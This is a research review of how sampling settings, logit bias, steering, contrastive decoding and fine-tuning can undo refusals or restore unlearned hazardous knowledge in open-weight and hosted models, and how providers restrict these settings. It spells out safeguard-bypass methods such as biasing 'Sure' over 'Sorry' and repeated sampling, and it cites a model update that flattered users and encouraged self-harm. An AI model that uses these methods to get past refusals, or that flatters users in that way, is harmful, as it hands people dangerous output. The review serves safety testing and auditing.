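The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecasts tend to be too high in typical cases but can be too low when the test misses a rare group of dangerous prompts. If such a group makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a test on 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, while a deployment with 100,000 would include about ten. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and tested this on a password game and a simple navigation task.

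Researchers can combine the two kinds of estimate. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the worst case among entirely new requests would be a harder test.

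## What releasing model weights changes

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights controls every inference-time setting and can leave out any safeguard that is not in the weights. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, but only the training safeguards are sure to come with a download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user with the weights can trivially disable filters on requests and responses. The user can disable refusal-gated decoding just as easily, because it is part of the software that runs the model. RULE changes the weights, so its effects remain after a download.

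A test at default settings understates the harmful behavior that someone who downloads a model can get from it. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B almost never gave a harmful response under greedy decoding, but repeated sampling produced at least one for most requests. Nobody can limit repeated attempts on a user's own machine the way a hosted service can.

Developers also can't recall model weights once they have released them. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Dangerous abilities also reach open models soon after closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the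 best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

### Fine-tuning as an alternative

The main objection to worrying about inference-time settings is that anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. In *RepSelect* (2026), fine-tuning on text chosen to reteach the forgotten subject restored unlearned knowledge more effectively than quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, or fine-tuning on other text. This was true for every unlearning method tested.

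Inference-time settings are easier to use than fine-tuning because they need no training run. Some also need no data, which can be the expensive part of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that a widely used set of documents and questions about hazardous knowledge cost over $200,000 to make. But the difference in data is smaller than it first appears, because fine-tuning can bring back suppressed knowledge without relevant data. In *DurableUn* (2026), a model scored 0.028 on material it had unlearned by gradient ascent, and 50 steps of fine-tuning on 200 unrelated examples raised the score to 0.436. Fine-tuning does need relevant data if the knowledge was never in the weights, but inference-time settings cannot recover such knowledge.

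How much computation an inference-time setting saves over fine-tuning depends on the setting. Changing the temperature requires no extra computation, while the longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Contrastive decoding avoids training but usually runs a second model for every response, so fine-tuning once might take less computation for someone who generates many responses.

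A user can also change a setting for a single request and then change it back, without altering the published weights. A website that checks uploaded models for tampering would find nothing, whereas a fine-tuned copy would at least contain altered weights.

Neither approach makes the underlying model much more capable if it only stops refusals. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning the company's open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. The altered models were still comparable to existing open models on tests of dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tasks.

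The objection is therefore mostly right about skilled attackers and the worst a model can do, but it is weaker for ordinary users. Someone who raises the temperature to get more varied stories isn't trying to remove refusals, and a fine-tuning test does not measure how often that person will see a harmful answer.

### Publishing the base model as well

Emulated disalignment needs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. A developer could prevent it by publishing only the safety-trained version, but users could still change the temperature, steer the activations or fine-tune the model. They might also find a substitute for the missing version, as auditors have done with a safety prompt.

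The base model is also a risk by itself, because a user may be able to get harmful text from it without any contrast.

Withholding the base model would make several kinds of research harder. Reichherzer and colleagues' method for estimating rare failures needs token probabilities from both the base model and the version trained from it. Diff Mining compares two versions to find hidden behaviors, and Bach and colleagues use the base model to strengthen safety training. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery of the refusal direction and of how much safety training depends on the first few tokens. O'Brien and colleagues published models trained with and without hazardous biology text, which gives other researchers a control that most recovery experiments lack.

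Withholding a base model makes the most sense when it contains hazardous knowledge that was removed from the public version and is hard to restore by fine-tuning, because the base model would then be the easiest way to get that knowledge. If a short fine-tuning run can restore the knowledge in the public version, withholding the base model gives little protection and still prevents outside audits. A developer could also share the base model only with vetted researchers, much as Thinking Machines proposes giving such researchers access to a model's internals before a full release.

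### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of the weights is to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A less strict version used a classifier to return some flagged documents to the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and caused no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

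The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material.

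O'Brien and colleagues also searched for changes to the activations that would make the models answer correctly, a test closely related to activation steering. These changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to score each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the changes gave the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, the changes introduced the correct answers instead of recovering knowledge.

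Filtering has clear limits:

- **Information in the prompt:** the filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.
- **General tendencies:** filtering has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these tendencies, unlike scientific facts, don't depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents.
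- **Implementation:** Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective.

A model trained on filtered data may still need safety training to refuse requests. Inference-time settings could weaken those refusals, even if they can't restore the facts that filtering removed.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered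 model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as a model treated with RMU. After the same training to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model.

Developers can also train a model to get worse at predicting the text they removed from its training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained models on filtered text and, after every 50 steps, added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents. It then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

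| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The gradient-ascent model performed almost as well as the unfiltered model on general text. Its advantage over document filtering also grew with model size. The smallest model needed three times as much fine-tuning to catch up as it did after document filtering, and the largest needed 20 times as much. But 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model, and none of the methods prevented it from catching up. On medical questions, the gradient-ascent model's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer fine-tuning run.

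These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts needed to answer specific questions.

The gradient-ascent model learned medicine more slowly than the filtered model, which had seen very little of it. This is evidence that the gradient-ascent model did not retain much hidden medical knowledge, but Glarou and Jaggi do not settle how much remains in either model.

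### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

Filtering requires a developer to label the pretraining data and retrain the model from scratch. Lee and colleagues tried to get a similar result from a model that already has the unwanted ability. They used ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability, then trained a new model with random starting weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation.

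Tests of the method covered Korean text, multiplication and division. The new models relearned these abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Results were weaker when the initial unlearning had worked badly. In the arithmetic test, unlearning with RMU left the original model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to retain. The copy of that model relearned multiplication and division faster than copies made after other unlearning methods.

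Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − s) × unlearned weights + s × b × random noise

Here s controls how much of the old model the damage replaces, and b scales the noise. At s = 0 the unlearned model is unchanged, and when s and b are both 1 the damage replaces it with a completely new starting point. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the material it should keep, or until it has gone through the training data once. More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to restore but requires more repair.

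At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, but used 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The results were less impressive for hazardous knowledge in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues reduced every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model with text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about 5%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which is plausible, but confirming it would require testing a longer one.

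### Testing unlearning with several recovery methods

An unlearned model can resist one recovery method but not another. The benchmark by Qian and colleagues tests three recovery methods that need no new information about the forgotten facts. For a selection of models and unlearning methods, the table shows what percentage of forgotten answers to direct questions each recovery method brought back.

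| Unlearning method and model | Random sampling | Lower-precision weights | Repeated key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4% | 85.7% | 51.9% |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| PALU, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| PALU, Qwen3-14B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 41.2% |
| Attention-Shifting, Qwen3-32B | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Someone who tested the last model only with lower-precision weights or repeated key words would have concluded that nothing could be recovered, but sampling brought back most of the answers. PALU, which makes the model's predictions less certain at selected tokens, appeared highly resistant to recovery on Llama-3.1-8B but halved that model's score on a general reasoning test. Its resistance did not carry over to Qwen3-14B.

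Without a control model that never learned the facts, these percentages may include lucky guesses. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and other media as well as text, includes such a control in its retraining test. The test gives the same amount of new training to the unlearned model and to a control trained only on the material meant to be kept, then compares how fast they learn. For quantization, the benchmark counts an increase in correct answers as recovery only if accuracy on matched control questions does not change by a similar amount.

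*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied quantization and brief retraining to 150 unlearned models to check how reliable 20 measures of unlearning were. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that a model's resistance to retraining on the forgotten subject can differ markedly from its resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated text. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) includes activation steering among its attacks and compares answers with and without it. That comparison also needs steering with random vectors as a control.

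### What developers and governments ask to test

Published risk assessments of open-weight models concentrate on fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas.

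In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling, along with internal tests and reviews by four outside organizations. In its assessment, the company states that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model and cites the research on the refusal direction, but it reports no tests of Inkling with activation steering, contrastive decoding or different sampling settings.

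Official guidance also emphasizes fine-tuning. AISI recommends testing the worst-case abilities of open-weight models after adversarial fine-tuning. It also recommends giving auditors full access to these models, because testing only inputs and outputs cannot measure the risks of modifying a model. Casper and colleagues say evaluations should also cover other modifications, including steering, model editing and pruning, which removes parts of a network.

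International guidance has not yet produced a common testing standard. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared approaches to open-weight models in the EU, the US, the UK and China, and found large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

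Developers could easily add inference-time settings to their existing tests. They already have every version of their model, and repeated sampling took Reisizadeh and colleagues only minutes with a small model. Fine-tuning would still be the better test of the worst a model can do, but tests at several temperatures would show how reliably it refuses when people download it and change the default settings.

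## Which settings hosted services expose

A company that hosts a model decides which inference-time settings its customers can change. Anthropic and OpenAI have withdrawn temperature and top-p from their most capable models, but customers can still send the same prompt many times and choose how much the model reasons before it answers.

The table shows what developers can set through Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs. It draws on Anthropic's guides to switching between models and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Create chat completion*, the last of which lists the fields a request can contain.

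| Model | Documentation from | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2025 | Both, in the same request |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | One or the other |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | August 2026 | Default values only |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | October 2026 | Temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | November 2026 | Only with reasoning turned off |
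| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | November 2026 | Default values only |

Anthropic withdrew the settings in two steps. In October 2025, it told developers moving to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.7* from Amazon's cloud service AWS, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything except the default. AWS dropped the same settings for the model, so customers can't change them there either. Anthropic applies the same rule to later Opus models, including Opus 5, and to Sonnet 5.

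OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never accept these fields. The GPT-6 guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released on November 17 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). OpenAI's *Changelog* mentions adjustable quality and complexity for the company's image generators, but no guidance scale.

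The rules can be hard to follow. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor complains that when a request doesn't mention reasoning, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 rejects it, because the two models have different reasoning defaults. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, developers compiled their own table of which models accept which fields.

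### The missing explanation

Neither company explains the withdrawal in these documents or connects it with safety. Anthropic recommends prompting as a replacement and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, but that doesn't explain why it removed the other settings.

OpenAI's restriction applies only when a model reasons, so it may have to do with how reasoning models work. This explanation fits Anthropic's restriction less well, because Opus 4.7 doesn't reason unless a request turns reasoning on, and Anthropic lists no exception for requests without reasoning.

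A developer trying to minimize leaks would not choose the remaining values. Both companies' interfaces default to a temperature of 1.0, and in the unlearning tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a low top-p would have limited leaks at that temperature much better than a high one.

### What each setting could bring back

Changing temperature or top-p doesn't steer a model toward any particular behavior, so these settings pose only a modest risk for models that refuse reliably. Howard and colleagues found that refusals failed more often at a temperature of 2.0, OpenAI's upper limit for older models, than at 1.0. Some refusals also failed at 1.0, so locking the temperature at that value would not prevent every failure.

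Repeated calls therefore remain the easiest way to look for a rare response. OpenAI's request format includes a field for requesting up to 128 responses at once, though support for fields varies by model. The table gives estimated costs for different numbers of responses at the prices Willison reports, assuming a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer each time.

| Responses to one prompt | What that number can do | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
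|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Match the largest sample in the leak@k tests | $2.66 | $0.67 |
| 10,000 | Match the sample per request used by Angell and colleagues | $208 | $52 |
| 300,000 | Rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000, if none fail | $6,240 | $1,560 |

Reasoning can raise these costs several times over. Anthropic, for example, bills Opus 5's reasoning as output even when it doesn't return the text. Price does little to stop somebody who wants one harmful answer and can quit at the first success, but it is a bigger obstacle for auditors, who need many prompts. Repeating the experiment by Angell and colleagues, with 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests, would cost about $65,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

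Monitoring may limit repeated attempts more than price does. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable identifier to each user, and since June it has offered them a dashboard of blocked requests sorted by that identifier, according to the OpenAI changelog. A user who sends the same harmful request thousands of times is easy to notice, but ten attempts look much like an ordinary user pressing "retry".

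Returning token probabilities doesn't change a model's output, but it reveals unlikely responses that sampling would miss. OpenAI's request format lets users ask for the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, estimating that probability to within about 10% by sampling takes roughly a million responses. A single request could return it if the token is among the top 20.

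Logit bias is more powerful because it changes the output in a direction that the user chooses. It adds a number b, between −100 and 100, to the logit of a chosen token:

new odds = old odds × eᵇ

In the earlier example, where the logit for "Sure" was 8 below that for "Sorry", a bias of 8 on "Sure" would make the two equally likely. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't list logit bias among the fields to remove, and the general request format still includes it, with a warning that support differs between models.

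A user who can see token probabilities and set logit biases has the two main ingredients of contrastive decoding. The user also needs a suitable second version of the model, and a hosted service does not have to offer one from before safety training. The contrast changes at every token, but a logit bias stays the same throughout a response, so a 500-token answer would take about 500 rounds of requests. Both models would have to continue the same unfinished text in each round.

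Anthropic no longer lets developers write the beginning of Claude's response, a restriction it introduced with Opus 4.6 and kept in later models. This may matter more for safety than the loss of the temperature setting, since forced openings succeeded under ordinary decoding almost half the time in the test by Bach and colleagues.

Logit bias also makes recovery hard to prove. If a tester boosts the token "Paris", any model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", even one that never learned geography, so the tester needs a control model here too.

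Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI's documented request fields do not provide. OpenAI does offer a feature called "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model extra text instructions while it works, not adding a vector to its activations.

Both companies have kept reasoning effort, an inference-time setting that controls how much a model reasons before and during its work. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, making a small model skip its reasoning improved its safety more than any change of temperature did. That model had weak safeguards, and more reasoning could instead help a better-trained model recognize a harmful request. So a refusal rate measured at one of the five effort levels Anthropic offers on Opus 5 may not hold at the others.

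### What users and auditors lose

The loss of reproducibility is smaller than it appears. AWS and Anthropic note that a temperature of 0 did not guarantee identical responses, and OpenAI's "seed" field, now deprecated, repeated the same random draws only on a best-effort basis. A low temperature did reduce variation between runs, though. On a benchmark of 500 questions where each answer has a 90% chance of being right, random draws alone would give the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.4 but costs ten times as much.

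People who want varied output lose a direct way to get it, since raising the temperature produced more variety without changing the prompt. A novelist can still ask for ten different openings, as Anthropic's prompting advice suggests, but the request itself affects what the model writes.

How much fixed settings limit an auditor depends on what the auditor wants to know. They matter little when measuring how a service treats its customers, because customers can't change the settings either, so only the default needs testing.

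These restrictions are a much bigger problem for an auditor who wants to know whether training removed a behavior or only suppressed it, because low rates at one fixed temperature are compatible with both. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues relied mostly on the probability that a model would produce a specific sentence, which outsiders can no longer obtain from GPT-6 Astra. The distinction between removal and suppression still matters if the company later restores a setting or somebody steals the weights.

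Researchers can use older models that accept more settings, but fewer of these models remain available. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down on October 23, 2026. Findings about GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 may not apply to newer models that went through different safety training.

Intermediaries can introduce a worse problem by accepting settings and then ignoring them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The request still succeeds, as if the model had used them. An auditor who tested several temperatures this way would find about the same refusal rate at each one and might conclude that the refusals withstand high temperatures. To check whether the temperature setting has any effect, an auditor can ask for a random first name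 100 times at each temperature and see whether the variety of names changes.

An error is less convenient, but it makes users less likely to think the setting took effect. Older versions of LiteLLM, another tool for sending requests to different providers, passed a temperature setting on to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rejected the request.

Automatic fallbacks can also complicate an audit. Opus 5 has classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic lets developers keep their applications running by having another model, such as Opus 4.8, answer those requests. An auditor who leaves the fallback on measures a mixture of two models, while one who turns it off still has to separate the classifiers' refusals from the model's own.

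### Options between full access and none

A provider could allow a limited range of temperatures, such as 0 to 1, instead of a single value. This would restore most of the lost consistency and let outsiders run standard greedy tests, without making outputs more random than they already are. Lowering the temperature makes a harmful answer more likely on prompts where it is already the model's most likely response, but ordinary users would often see that answer at the default too.

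Allowing temperatures slightly above 1 would help with creative writing and add limited risk. If "Sorry" and "Sure" were the only possible tokens, and the logit for "Sorry" were 8 higher, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 would multiply the odds of "Sure" by about 4, while raising it to 2 would multiply them by about 55. Providers that want to offer high temperatures could also use refusal-gated decoding, which preserves most of the refusals a model gives under greedy decoding.

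Filters on finished responses work at any setting because they don't depend on how the model chose its words. OpenAI offers one that developers can add to a request. It either scores or blocks the prompt and response, according to the OpenAI reference. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and a filter misses 5% of such answers. Over 128 tries, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 72% to 6%. This assumes the filter's misses are independent. If it consistently misses a certain kind of answer, repeated tries will eventually get one through. Unusual wording at high temperatures might also make misses more common.

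Providers could also restore the withdrawn settings for vetted researchers only. They already run similar programs for other purposes. OpenAI's Daybreak program gives approved security professionals two tiers of access to its models, with separate approval for models trained for tasks such as penetration testing. Organizations also need approval to use OpenAI's biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind. In its changelog, OpenAI describes these programs as access to particular models and doesn't mention extra sampling settings or token probabilities. Security researchers can request reduced restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A similar program for auditors could include token probabilities, earlier versions of a model and, under closer supervision, activation steering.

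A drawback of vetted access is that the company being audited decides who qualifies. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, or the company could commit to publishing its reasons for each rejection. Either arrangement would be less open than a setting that anyone can change, but would allow tests that are impossible at the default.

A provider should run its safety tests across the full range of settings it permits, including combinations. In the earlier sampling example, a high temperature made "Sure" much more likely only when combined with a low top-k, so testing each setting separately would have missed the riskiest case. Five values each for temperature and top-p make 25 combinations. Sonnet 4.5 lets a request change only one of the two, which reduces the number to nine. This rule is a reasonable compromise for a provider that wants to offer both settings and still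 test every combination its customers can use.
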